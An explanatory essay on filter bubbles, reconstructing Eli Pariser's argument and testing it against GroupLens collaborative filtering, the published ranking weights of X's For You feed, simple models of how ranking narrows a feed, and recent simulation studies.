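# Personalised filtering and the filter bubble: less noise, and the risk of seeing only one viewpoint

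## Where the filter-bubble argument came from

A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees online, caused by a personalised filter, which is software that selects and orders items for each person using data about them. The American activist Eli Pariser popularised the term in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He worried, mainly for political reasons, that people who get their news from services that predict their tastes might see only the views they already hold, without noticing. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a filter bubble and how common filter bubbles are, but the term has spread well beyond universities. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, follows its spread to Barack Obama's 2017 farewell speech as US president, in which Obama warned that too many people found it safer to retreat into their own bubbles.

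A feed is the list of posts a service shows a reader, such as the photographs and messages that appear when someone opens the Facebook app. Noise means posts the reader would rather not have spent time on, such as an advert for garden furniture that a shop puts in a neighbourhood group four times in one week. A post the reader disagrees with is not necessarily noise, since a neighbour's post against a new cycle lane may annoy a cyclist and still be worth reading.

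Engagement means the clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time that a service records for a post. A personalised filter uses records like these to predict what each person will want next, so a video app may offer cookery to one member of a household and football to another. A ranked feed is a feed that a personalised filter has put in order. A chronological feed lists posts from the accounts a reader follows, newest first, without predicting what will interest them. Suppose a cousin posted a wedding photograph yesterday and a colleague posted a picture of lunch five minutes ago. A ranked feed may put the wedding on top because the reader usually taps on the cousin's posts, while a chronological feed puts the lunch on top.

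### The Daily Me and its critics

The idea of a filter for each reader was a hopeful one at first. In 1994 Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Lab, thought that television viewers had hundreds of channels, most of them dull, and that flicking through them no longer worked. As Pariser recounts it, he proposed software that would learn what each viewer watched and fetch the right programmes. He expected people to adjust the political leaning of what they saw much as they already adjusted the brightness. The same software could read every newspaper and newswire and print a summary for a single reader, which he named the Daily Me. Researchers were already building working filters, including GroupLens, which used other readers' ratings to predict how much someone would like a post on a discussion board.

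Jaron Lanier, one of the creators of virtual reality, thought personalised software assistants were a mistake. He wrote that software could only hold a cartoon of a person's interests, and that the person would then see a cartoon of the world. He also thought companies were more likely to build assistants that advertisers could bribe than ones that served their users, because a perfect assistant would screen out the advertising that paid for online commerce.

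Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), two researchers at MIT's business school, asked in *Electronic Communities* whether the internet would produce a global village or "cyberbalkans", a population split into islands of shared interest. They started from the limits of attention, since technology had sped up communication but not people's ability to absorb information. The search engine AltaVista had indexed more than 33 million articles and pages by May 1996. Reading one month's new listings would have taken over five years, at ten seconds a page for eight hours a day.

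Each person can deal with only a limited number of others. Geography used to determine who most of them were, and it mixed people regardless of their preferences. Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker lived in the same town. Once distance stops mattering, the baker can spend his time with other bakers, learning more about bread and less about meat and drink.

In Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's small model, each person has a knowledge profile, which lists how much they know about each topic. The similarity of two people is the cosine of the angle between their profiles, which is 1 when the profiles match and 0 when they have nothing in common. A second index measures how separate communities are, from 0 if everyone belongs to every community to 1 if no two communities share a member.

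Their worked example has twelve people, four for each of three interests. When people can reach only their neighbours, they mix, with an average similarity of 0.77 and a separation index of 0.35. When everyone can reach everyone, but people can still manage only a limited number of contacts and prefer others who share their interest, similarity falls to 0.27 and separation rises to 1. The model gives the same figures for twelve people who never communicate at all. Similarity is 0.27 because 18 of the 66 possible pairs share an interest and match perfectly, while the other 48 have nothing in common.

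The numbers come from a diagram, not from observation, and the result assumes that people have room for fewer contacts than there are kinds of people and that they prefer their own kind. If they prefer variety instead, the same technology can mix them more thoroughly than geography did. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson stressed that fragmentation was only one possible outcome. In their example, people narrow their own contacts by choosing whom to talk to, and the technology makes the choosing easier. Researchers call the tendency to choose material one agrees with selective exposure, and it can operate without any filter.

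Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, turned the worry into a claim about democracy in his book *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that a healthy system of free expression needs more than the absence of censorship. People should come across material they would not have chosen in advance, and most citizens should have some experiences in common. Streets and parks provide unplanned encounters, as when a person crossing a park meets protesters. General-interest newspapers and broadcasters do too, since a reader turning to the sports pages may pass a headline about a famine. Common experiences give strangers something to talk about and some reason to treat a problem as a shared one. A perfect Daily Me would remove both the unplanned encounters and the common experiences. Sunstein once proposed requiring sites that gather information to show their audiences both sides, an idea modelled on the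 "fairness doctrine", an old American broadcasting rule, but he later changed his mind.

### Google's change and Pariser's book

By the time Pariser took up the subject, companies were already using the filters on hundreds of millions of people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he started an online petition for a nonviolent response, which gathered half a million supporters in under a month, according to Time's *Bursting the Bubble*. That led him to MoveOn.org, a left-leaning campaigning group that organised by email. He had expected the internet to connect citizens to one another and to their leaders without gatekeepers, but by 2010 he thought software had taken over the gatekeepers' role.

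He dates the change to 4 December 2009, when Google extended personalised search to everybody. Until then, Google had tailored results only for people who were signed in to an account with Web History switched on. *SEOs Freak Out* (2009), from Search Engine Roundtable, quoted Google's announcement that it would also tailor results for signed-out users, based on 180 days of searches linked to an anonymous cookie (a small file that identifies a browser). Marketing Mag's *Google picture search, extends personalised search* quoted an early complaint from the head of a search-marketing agency, who said searchers might see only sources they typically agreed with and asked what Al Gore would find if he searched for climate change.

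Pariser opens his book by comparing two Google searches. In the spring of 2010, while oil from BP's Deepwater Horizon well was spreading through the Gulf of Mexico, he asked two friends to search for "BP". Both were educated, white, left-leaning women living in the north-eastern United States. One got news, with links about the spill on the first page. The other got investment information, and her first page had nothing on the spill apart from an advertisement by BP. The number of results also differed, at about 180 million for one friend and 139 million for the other. Pariser reasoned that if results differed this much between two such similar people, they would differ even more between his friends and an elderly Republican in Texas.

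His second example is his own Facebook feed. He leans left, but he had befriended some conservatives because he wanted to read what they shared. He noticed that their links had stopped appearing in Top News, Facebook's ranked feed. He believed Facebook's software had filtered them out because he clicked on his progressive friends' links more often than on his conservative friends' links, and on Lady Gaga videos more often than on either.

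Pariser acknowledges that people have always picked media that suited them, but he argues that the filter bubble differs in three ways. First, each person is alone in it, whereas viewers of a golf channel share the channel with other golf fans. Second, it is invisible. People who watch a conservative or liberal news station generally know its slant, but Google does not tell its users what it has inferred about them or why they get the results they get. He made the same point to the *New Statesman*, saying that anyone who picks up the *Guardian* knows what its editors are doing. Third, people choose to turn on Fox News, but they do not choose to enter the bubble, because personalised filters come with the service.

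Google's 2009 change fits this description fairly well, though not perfectly. The New York Times' *Google Expands User Profiling* reported that a "view customizations" link on the results page would explain the tailoring and how to stop it, but only users who clicked the link would see this notice. eWeek pointed out that the tailoring was on unless a user opted out, and Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone's Search Results* added that signed-out users could delete their stored history but could not look at it.

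Much of the book is about what citizens lose to personalised filtering. Pariser grew up near Lincolnville, Maine, a hamlet of nine hundred people whose residents met in the school a few times a year to argue about zoning and speed limits. Wealthy summer visitors, back-to-the-land hippies and families who had been poor for generations all had to listen to one another, and they usually reached a decision. He thinks democracy needs some version of those meetings. A feed built on likes also favours pleasant stories, because it is easier to press "Like" on a friend's marathon than on a report of the bloodiest month in Darfur for two years. Subjects such as homelessness and prisons therefore drop out of view, even where no one's opinions are at stake. A newspaper's front page, by contrast, showed a big scandal even to readers who skipped the politics inside.

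### The argument in five premises

The five premises below are a reconstruction of Pariser's argument about one-sided views. He does not set it out in numbered steps, and he also makes several arguments about privacy, creativity and advertising.

1. There is too much to read, so something must select.
2. A filter that predicts what you like shows you more of what you already agree with.
3. The filter does this, unseen, beyond what your own choices would do.
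4. Seeing one side changes what you think.
5. The loss outweighs the convenience, so filters should be built differently.

Premise 1 is the best supported. By Pariser's count, people were sending some 210 billion emails a day when he wrote, along with at least 60 million Facebook updates, 50 million tweets and 900,000 blog posts. Nobody reads even a small fraction of that, and Pariser says he relied on Google to write the book.

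Pariser argues for premise 2 from psychology. Reading things that confirm one's ideas is easy and pleasant, while reading things that challenge them is tiring. People therefore click more on the first sort, and software that learns from clicks will supply more of it. He cites experiments as evidence of this tendency. After a rough football game between Princeton and Dartmouth in 1951, psychologists showed students from both universities the same film and asked them to count the fouls. Princeton students saw Dartmouth commit 9.8 on average, and Dartmouth students saw their own team commit 4.3. This is decent evidence that people see what they want to see, but the study involved no filter, and the step from biased viewers to biased feeds is Pariser's inference. His own feed also complicates the premise. He reports seeing plenty of news about the prominent conservatives Sarah Palin and Glenn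 Beck, because his progressive friends posted it to express their dismay. He rarely saw anything that shook his assumptions, which is a subtler complaint than the absence of the other side.

Premise 3 is the most important because it separates Pariser's argument from the older worry about people choosing agreeable company, but it also relies most on anecdote. The BP comparison involved two people and one query, so it cannot show whether the difference came from predicted interests or from something more ordinary, such as the place or time of the search. The story of the disappearing conservatives is one user's impression of his own feed, and Pariser qualifies his explanation of what Facebook was doing with "apparently". His endnotes give no source for either story, and the often-repeated claim that Google used fifty-seven signals to guess who a searcher was comes from an interview with someone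 he does not name. Bruns calls the whole concept vague and "founded in anecdotes". In fairness, outsiders had few ways to get better evidence in 2010. Jonathan McPhie, who worked on personalised search at Google, told Pariser that even the company could hardly guess how its algorithms would shape any one user's experience.

For premise 4, Pariser draws on experiments with other media. In a 1982 study, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed residents of New Haven six days of television news that he had edited differently for different groups. Among those who saw extra stories on pollution, the issue rose from fifth to second in a ranking of six national problems. In a 1977 study, people who encountered the same plausible statements several times over a few weeks became more likely to believe them, whether or not they were true. These studies only partly bear on the premise. Iyengar's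 viewers changed their minds about which problems mattered, which is different from changing their political views. Pariser also cites the rumour that Obama was a Muslim, which 15 per cent of Americans believed during the 2008 campaign and nearly twice as many afterwards, with the sharpest rise among the college-educated. He adopts a journalist's explanation, that educated partisans follow more partisan news, and predicts that the filter bubble would automate the process.

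Premise 5 is a judgement about values, and Pariser defends it as one. He argues that what suits people as consumers may not suit them as citizens, and that what they click on today may not be what they would, on reflection, want to have read. He does not want the old editors back in sole charge, since they gave too little space to the genocide in Rwanda, and he rejects a legal duty to show both sides because he fears it would stifle experiment. Instead, he wants companies to explain what their filters do and the law to give people control over their own data. He suggests an "Important" button beside "Like", and a slider that runs from things the reader likes to things other people like and the reader will probably hate. He also wants designers to add some randomness, though he admits that this will mean fewer clicks, at least in the short run.

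## How a personalised filter ranks posts, and when ranking narrows a feed

Usenet readers had too much to read before the web had feeds. In early 1994, Usenet was a worldwide collection of more than 8,000 discussion boards, called newsgroups, on subjects from film to football. It carried over 100 megabytes of messages a day, and more than 140,000 people had posted within a fortnight. According to *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994), almost everyone complained about the noise, and many gave up reading.

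Newsgroup readers already had some ways to avoid unwanted posts. A busy newsgroup could split into narrower ones, some newsgroups had a moderator who approved each message, and readers could list subjects and authors to hide in a "kill file". But a moderator imposed one person's taste on the whole group, and a kill file could match only names and strings of text.

### GroupLens and other readers' ratings

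GroupLens used collaborative filtering, a method that relies on the opinions of other readers. After reading a message, readers could rate it from 1 to 5, under a pseudonym if they liked. Servers collected the ratings and predicted how each reader would rate messages they had not yet opened. The method depends on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again.

The servers first measured how closely each pair of readers agreed, using a correlation coefficient. For each message both had rated, the servers took the difference between each reader's rating and that reader's average, then multiplied the two differences together. They added up these products and divided the total by the square root of the product of the two readers' summed squared differences. The result is 1 if the two readers' ratings rise and fall exactly together, 0 if there is no relation between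 them, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls.

The prediction then starts from the reader's own average and moves up or down according to what the others thought:

*predicted rating = reader's average + [sum of (other reader's rating − other reader's average) × correlation] ÷ [sum of the correlations, ignoring minus signs]*

In the invented table below, the question is what Ann would think of message 5.

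| Message | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | ? | 3 | 1 |

Over the first four messages, Ann's ratings average 3, Ben's 2 and Carla's 3. Ben rates more harshly than Ann, but his ratings go up and down with hers, so their correlation is 1. Carla's correlation with Ann is −0.5. For each message, Carla's distance from her average is multiplied by Ann's distance from hers, and these products add up to −4. Each woman's squared distances add up to 8, so the −4 is divided by the square root of 8 × 8.

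Ben gave message 5 a 3, one point above his average. Carla gave it a 1, two points below hers. The top of the fraction is 1 × 1 plus −2 × −0.5, or 2, and the bottom is 1 + 0.5, or 1.5. Ann's prediction is therefore 3 + 2 ÷ 1.5, or 4.33. Carla's low rating raises the prediction because Ann tends to like what Carla does not. A plain average of the two ratings would have been 2. For a fourth reader, Dan, whose earlier ratings match Carla's exactly, the same two ratings give a prediction of 1.33.

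This calculation does not use the content of message 5. If the message argued for a higher tax on petrol, it would appear near the top of Ann's list and near the bottom of Dan's, even though nobody had recorded their politics. This is the simplest mechanism behind Pariser's second premise, and it needs only a table of ratings in which people on the same political side tend to rate messages alike.

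Resnick and colleagues asked whether readers who relied on a small group with similar interests would break the "global village" into isolated tribes. They thought some splitting was inevitable and even desirable, since nobody could keep up with all the news, and that what mattered was whether the groups would be closed or permeable. They also thought their filter, GroupLens, might mix people more than Usenet's existing newsgroups did. Football fans had already split into a newsgroup for each professional team, so a good article by a Buffalo Bills supporter about a coming game against the Dallas Cowboys would never reach Cowboys fans if it appeared only in the Bills newsgroup. In one large newsgroup with GroupLens, it could reach both sets of fans.

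Early evidence that the predictions worked was thin. Four people at the University of Minnesota who tried an early version all found that the predictions matched their interests fairly closely after a start-up period, but they abandoned the film newsgroup because none of them would read a quarter of its messages. An earlier study had found very small correlations between five people's tastes in newswire articles, which cast some doubt on the basic assumption. Resnick and colleagues replied that a larger group might contain better-matched pairs, and that two people might agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so they kept a separate table of ratings for each newsgroup.

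### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

Few people would bother to rate every post they see, so today's platforms rank posts by engagement, which they can record without asking. The best-documented current example is For You, the default ranked feed on X (formerly Twitter). X published the feed's code on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026) and added the ranking weights on 13 August (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). Pariser had no comparable information in 2010. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that people outside the company could run the ranker themselves.

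X first gathers candidates from recent posts by accounts the reader follows and from posts by everybody else. To search the second group, software represents the reader and each post as lists of numbers, learned from past engagement, and fetches the posts that look promising for that reader. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. Of these, 50 survive the ranking and 35 reach the reader. The ranking keeps 15 extra because a later check removes some posts.

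Next, a neural network of the type behind chatbots estimates how likely the reader is to like each candidate post, reply to it, share it, follow its author, report it and so on. According to the walk-through, there are about sixty such predictions. Mick, who has followed each release of the code and wrote about the latest one in early December 2026, counts 31 scores in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The network assesses each post separately, so a post's predictions do not depend on which other posts are in the pool.

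The ranker then multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

*score = (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + …*

*X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists the August weights, and Mick gives the December values. The table shows the weights that appear in both sources.

| What the reader might do | August 2026 | December 2026 |
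|---|---|---|
| Copy the link to the post | 20 | 20 |
| Reply, when reader and author follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Send it in a private message | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Like it | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on it | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report it | −234 | −234 |

In August, an ordinary reply, meaning one to someone who does not follow the reader back, had a weight of 5. Each second of predicted viewing time added 0.004.

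These weights apply to the predicted probabilities that one reader will take each action, not to a tally of what other people have done. People misread them as soon as X released them, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are also very rare, so their predicted probability is typically tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score. According to a comment in the code, the sizes of the weights reflect this rarity as well as how much X values each action.

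An invented example shows how the sum works. A cyclist follows two accounts that do not follow her back. One has posted a photograph of a sunrise and the other an argument against a new cycle lane. The last two rows use the published weights, with the reply weight kept at 5.

| | Sunrise photograph | Argument against the cycle lane |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she likes it | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that she replies | 1% | 6% |
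| Chance that she taps "not interested" | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Score with August weights | 0.107 | 0.152 |
| Score with December weights | 0.136 | 0.113 |

With the August weights, the argument ranks first, although she is four times as likely to like the photograph. Its lead comes from replies, and a cyclist's reply to that argument is probably a rebuttal. So a filter built on engagement does not exactly predict what people like, contrary to Pariser's second premise, and it can rank posts from the other side highly. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported a study that found X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

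The December weights reverse the order, though the reader has not changed. Likes and "not interested" both gained weight, while the weight of a reply stayed the same. Offsetting one "not interested" tap took 8.6 replies in August and 11.1 in December, but the number of likes needed fell from 86 to 79. The weights change often, so any account of what X's feed favours needs a date. Mick lists five values for the "not interested" weight between August and December. In 2023 X, then called Twitter, published a formula in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. In August 2026 a reply counted 10 times as much. The 2023 formula also appeared to ignore how long people would look at a post, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted at the time.

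The score is then adjusted. In the August code, a second post from the same author kept only 62.5 per cent of its score, a third 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the reader does not follow lost a quarter of their score, and so did replies and reposts from accounts the reader does follow. One post by a little-known author could move up to around fifteenth place, to give new writers some chance of an audience. The author had to have fewer than 1,000 followers in August, and by December the limit was 50,000. A last step picks posts that score well without being too similar to one another.

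X also labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says it ignores predicted replies when ranking posts labelled as fishing for replies, though Mick could not confirm that the final switch for this was on.

These adjustments spread the feed across authors and kinds of post, but as the walk-through describes them, none measures which political side a post comes from. The closest to a political rule is a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which keeps some posts out of recommendations because of electoral law. Two rules favour accounts the reader already follows. One lowers the scores of strangers' posts. The other is a check after ranking that applies 26 more rules to those posts, so a mistaken spam label can hide a stranger's post but not a followed account's. Both give more weight to the reader's own choice of accounts, which makes it harder to judge Pariser's third premise,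 that the filter narrows a feed more than people's own choices would.

Anyone can read the weights in the published code, but the probabilities come from a trained network, and the weights don't show whether that network gives one party's posts higher probabilities than another's. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, thought the code was less transparent than it first seemed. Earlier versions had openly contained preferences for Elon Musk's posts and measurements that distinguished Republicans from Democrats, while the newer version leaves the selection to the network.

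### How a small preference becomes a narrow feed

A filter that shows 35 posts out of a few thousand lets through roughly one in a hundred. That fraction affects how one-sided a feed becomes, and a simple model shows why.

Suppose that half the candidate posts agree with the reader's politics and half oppose them. Each post has a score drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Agreeing posts then get a bonus, *d*, which stands for everything that makes the filter predict more engagement with them, such as the reader tapping "like" on them slightly more often. The feed shows the 5 per cent of posts with the highest scores.

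| Bonus *d* | Chance that a random agreeing post outscores a random opposing one | Opposing posts in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 26% |
| 1 | 76% | 10% |
| 2 | 92% | 0.5% |

A bonus of 0.5 is a mild preference. If one post were drawn at random from each side, the opposing post would still rank higher more than a third of the time. Yet the bonus reduces opposing posts from half of the pool to about a quarter of the feed.

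With the bonus fixed at 0.5, the share of opposing posts also depends on how many posts the feed shows. If there are 1,000 candidates, 500 from each side, and the feed shows the top half, about 200 of its 500 posts are opposing, or 40 per cent. If it shows the top 5 per cent, about 13 of 50 are opposing, or 26 per cent. If it shows the top 1 per cent, 2 of 10 are opposing, or 20 per cent. The same mild preference narrows a feed more when the filter shows a smaller share of the candidates.

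This happens because of the shape of the bell curve. Shifting the curve slightly to the right makes little difference near the middle, where both sides have plenty of posts, but a large difference far out, where the curve falls steeply. Among posts with a score of exactly *t*, the ratio of agreeing to opposing posts is e to the power (*dt* − *d*²/2). When *d* is 0.5, that ratio is 1 at the cut-off for the top half of posts, about 2.3 at the cut-off for the top 5 per cent, and about 3.3 at the cut-off for the top 1 per cent.

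This means Pariser's argument doesn't depend on a strong or sinister filter. A feed can narrow even if the reader doesn't dislike the other side and no engineer thought about politics. It also means that premises 1 and 2 reinforce each other, since a feed of fixed length shows a smaller share of posts when there is more to read.

The model leaves out a good deal and assumes that scores follow a bell curve, so the effect on a real service may differ. If the scores instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, and the overall spread stays the same, opposing posts make up 35 per cent of the top half and 33 per cent of both the top 5 per cent and the top 1 per cent. The feed still leans towards agreement, but stricter selection hardly adds to the lean. Which curve fits better depends on how a platform's highest scores are distributed, which cannot be worked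 out from X's weights alone.

The pool is rarely half and half, either. Someone who mostly follows people on their own side has a lopsided pool before ranking starts, and much of what they see will not be political. The model leaves out limits on repeated authors and similar posts, and those limits may bring back some opposing posts. It also uses the same *d* for every reader and every subject, though a person might enjoy arguing about football and avoid arguing about abortion.

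The bonus can also be negative. If a reader replies to opposing posts more often than agreeing ones, as the cyclist in the earlier example does, agreeing posts are at a disadvantage. With *d* at −0.5, opposing posts make up 74 per cent of the top 5 per cent. The same ranking method could show one reader mostly agreeing posts and another mostly opposing ones, depending partly on the weights given to replies and to "not interested". A platform could therefore change the political mixture of its feeds by adjusting those weights for non-political reasons.

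### Clicks as the next lesson

The model so far describes a single moment, but real filters keep learning, largely from how people respond to posts the filter has already chosen to show them. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, give the example of someone who watches several anime clips. The system infers a taste for anime, recommends more of it and so collects more clicks on anime, until travel and science gradually drop out of the feed.

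How much a feed narrows depends on how the filter uses clicks. Suppose a reader clicks on 15 per cent of the posts she sees that agree with her views and 10 per cent of those that oppose them, and her first feed has 500 of each. She clicks on 75 agreeing posts and 50 opposing ones, so 60 per cent of her clicks are on agreeing posts. A crude filter uses that share to make the next feed 60 per cent agreeing. Her tastes stay the same, but 69 per cent of her clicks are now on agreeing posts because she sees more of them. The next feed is therefore 69 per cent agreeing, and the one after that 77 per cent. The figure reaches 88 per cent after five rounds and 98 per cent after ten.

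A more careful filter divides the clicks by the number of posts it showed. This gives 15 per cent and 10 per cent every time, so the spiral never starts. Modern filters work more like this, because they train on the posts people ignored as well as those they clicked. But they also use the reader's history directly. In X's code, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the software that searches for posts by strangers works partly from the reader's recent engagement, so clicks affect which posts enter the pool as well as how they rank. A reader can therefore change the pool by engaging with different things.

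Careful bookkeeping does not remove the problem completely, for a reason Resnick and colleagues identified in 1994. If the first few readers rate a message too highly, others will open it and correct the mistake, but if they rate it too low, the people who would have liked it may never look. Something similar can happen in a single reader's feed. If a filter wrongly predicts that she will enjoy posts that oppose her views, it will show them, and her scrolling past will correct the error. If it wrongly predicts that she will dislike them, it will show so few that it collects little evidence of the error, and her feed can stay narrow.

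Resnick and colleagues suggested rewarding people with money, fame or access to other people's ratings for reading messages that had received poor early ratings. To compare rival filters fairly, they also asked volunteers in their next trial to read and rate every message in a fixed set, whatever the predictions were. X's slot for little-known authors is a modest version of the first idea, but it tests new posts and doesn't particularly help readers who never see the other side's posts.

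### What happens over many rounds

*Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) was an early study of the loop in real use. It followed users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by the GroupLens research group in Minnesota, and measured how varied their films were over time. The films that the site recommended became slightly less varied. But the range of films people watched narrowed less among those who took the recommendations than among those who ignored them, and those who took them also gave the films they watched higher ratings. The users sorted themselves into the two groups, so the difference may reflect the sort of person who takes advice about films. Still, the result goes against the idea that following a filter is what narrows people's choices.

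Researchers have since turned to simulation, where they can run the same users through different filters. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, distinguished how much people differ from each other in what they consume from how varied each person's own consumption is. Earlier work had tended to treat the two as one trade-off. In the 2024 simulations, filters that learned from past behaviour mainly made people more like one another and had little effect on the variety of each person's consumption. By the paper's definition this reduced filter bubbles, which require people to differ from each other in what they consume.

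Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, studied how easily someone could escape a filter bubble. They built 200 simulated users from real people's film and book histories and had a language model play each of them for eight rounds, retraining the filter after every round. In one run, the researchers instructed the users to explore beyond their tastes. In the other, the same users relied on the recommendations. For each round, the researchers divided the number of categories recommended to the explorers by the number recommended to the passive users, then averaged these ratios. A ratio of 1 means that trying to escape makes no difference, and a higher ratio means that it helps.

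In one comparison, changing users' behaviour affected the variety of their recommendations more than switching filters did. Feng and colleagues also found a trade-off between a filter's accuracy and how easily users could escape the bubble. Surprisingly, adding a little randomness to the recommendations did not weaken the bubble, which seems to count against Pariser's suggestion that designers should add some.

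This evidence is weaker than it looks because of how the ratio works. Suppose the explorers see nine categories and the passive users see six, a ratio of 1.5. If random extras give everyone two more categories, the figures become eleven and eight, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. The score gets worse even though everyone sees more. Feng and colleagues present it as a strength that the measure stays the same when both groups' variety grows in proportion, and it probably is one for separating the filter's effect from the user's. But the randomness might still benefit a person who never tries to escape, and the ratio would not show that benefit.

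Yang and colleagues tested a newer design, the generative recommender. An ordinary recommender gives each item an identification number and scores the items one by one. A generative recommender describes each item as a short string of codes and produces the string one code at a time, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. Similar items share their opening codes. If the recommender often produces one popular opening code, it could crowd out whole groups of items that start with other codes, but it could also spread attention over all the items that share the popular one.

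Researchers ran two generative and two conventional recommenders on Amazon shopping data, with 5,000 simulated customers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games. A language model played each customer, starting from a real purchase history. In each of 15 rounds, every customer picked one item from a recommended list, and the recommenders then retrained on the choices. The generative recommenders generally kept each customer's recommendations more varied, and customers' lists grew alike more slowly. However, the product codes they generated could still become more concentrated over the rounds. Larger models kept more variety and more niche products in their recommendations. Codes based on which products the same people bought led to more narrowing than codes based on what the products were, perhaps because purchase-based codes also reflect popularity.

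When different people's recommendations become more alike, Yang and colleagues count this as a symptom of narrowing, while Anwar and colleagues count it as a move away from filter bubbles. Researchers could therefore get the same simulation results and draw opposite conclusions, depending on how they define a filter bubble.

Simulations like these can show that a loop can narrow a feed under stated conditions, and which design choices speed up the narrowing. They are much less informative about how much real people's feeds narrow. Yang and colleagues say the most direct test would be to give real users different recommenders, but that such a study is hard to run, repeat and control.

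Some of the gap comes from how the simulations work. Every customer in Yang and colleagues' study had to choose something from every list, whereas a bored person can close the app. The explorers in Feng and colleagues' study were following instructions, so we can't tell from the study how many real readers would make the effort to explore. The simulations also recommend films, books, toys and office supplies rather than political views, which people may avoid or seek out because they find them offensive. Finally, the simulated users have no friends, newspapers or television, so the recommended list is their only source of anything new.

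## What filtering does for readers: less noise

From 31 May to 30 July 2003, users of Slashdot, a technology news and discussion site, posted 489,948 comments, or about 8,000 a day. Reading one day's comments at half a minute each would have taken 67 hours. In *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Lampe and Resnick (2004) studied how the site handled this volume.

Given numbers like these, it is hard to dispute Pariser's first premise, that something must select what readers see. But the selection need not differ for each reader, and several of the filters that made early online discussion bearable gave everyone the same selection. The benefit of personalised filtering therefore depends on how much noise simpler filters can remove, and on what counts as noise.

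### Noise and disagreement

Noise comes in roughly four kinds. Spam and abuse waste readers' time or make a place unpleasant. Off-topic posts might be good in another thread. Repetition makes people read the same thing twice. Poor-quality posts, such as an assertion with no reason behind it, give readers nothing to use. Software can catch an advert pasted into forty threads by matching the text. Poor quality is much harder to detect, because somebody has to decide whether an argument is good. People tend to judge an argument more harshly when they dislike its conclusion, so they can easily mistake disagreement for noise.

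Suppose a town plans to replace the parking on its high street with a cycle lane, and a thread about the plan has ten comments. One advertises garden furniture, one asks about a lost cat, and one repeats an earlier comment word for word. Of the other seven, four support the lane and three oppose it. Two readers, Ellen and Farid, support the lane.

Ellen and Farid both hide the advert, the cat and the duplicate. Ellen also hides two comments she finds badly argued: a supporter's remark that all drivers are idiots, and an opponent's unsupported claim that the lane will close every shop in the street. Farid hides all three opposing comments, including one from a shopkeeper who spent a week counting how her customers arrived and found that most came by car.

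Ellen has hidden five comments and Farid six, and four of them are the same. Software that only counted taps on "hide" would treat them as having similar standards. Yet Ellen sees three comments for the lane and two against it, while Farid sees four for and none against. Ellen hides bad arguments on either side, and one of those she hid was for the lane. Farid hid a shopkeeper's careful count that he would have kept if it had favoured cyclists. A tap on "not interested" does not record the reader's reason, and X's published weights give every such tap the same value.

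Some people filter out mostly the views they disagree with, while others filter both sides about equally. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* described a study of people who could remove comments on a political cause. For some participants, the cause had become part of their sense of who they were, which psychologists call identity fusion. They removed almost 30 per cent of the comments that conflicted with their views and about 16 per cent of those that agreed with them. Participants with weak fusion removed about 20 per cent of both. If the comments were evenly split, the first group would remove about 23 per cent overall and the second 20 per cent, so the totals would barely distinguish them.

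### Kill files, scores and votes

Discussion forums have used personal filters, which hide posts from one reader, and shared filters, which hide them from everyone. Some have combined the two.

| Filter | Who decides | Whose view changes | What it catches best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill file or block list | One reader | That reader's | Persistent pests, unwanted subjects |
| Community rules and moderators | A few people | Everyone's | Spam, abuse, off-topic posts |
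| Reddit votes | Any user | Everyone's | Dull or poor-quality posts |
| Slashdot scores | Thousands of users, in turn | Everyone's, but each reader sets the cut-off | Dull or poor-quality posts |
| Ranked feed | Software trained on engagement | One reader's | Posts like those the reader has ignored or hidden |

Usenet readers used kill files to hide chosen names and phrases. Modern block lists are similar, hiding every post by the accounts on them. Both work well against someone who posts the same rant every day, but they also hide that person's good posts, and they can silence a dissenter without anyone having decided to. For example, one of a newsgroup's forty regulars might keep defending an unpopular view. If thirty of the others add her to their kill files, only nine still see her posts, and she has no way of finding out. Some services let people subscribe to one another's block lists,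 which saves effort, but subscribers never see the posts that put someone on the list.

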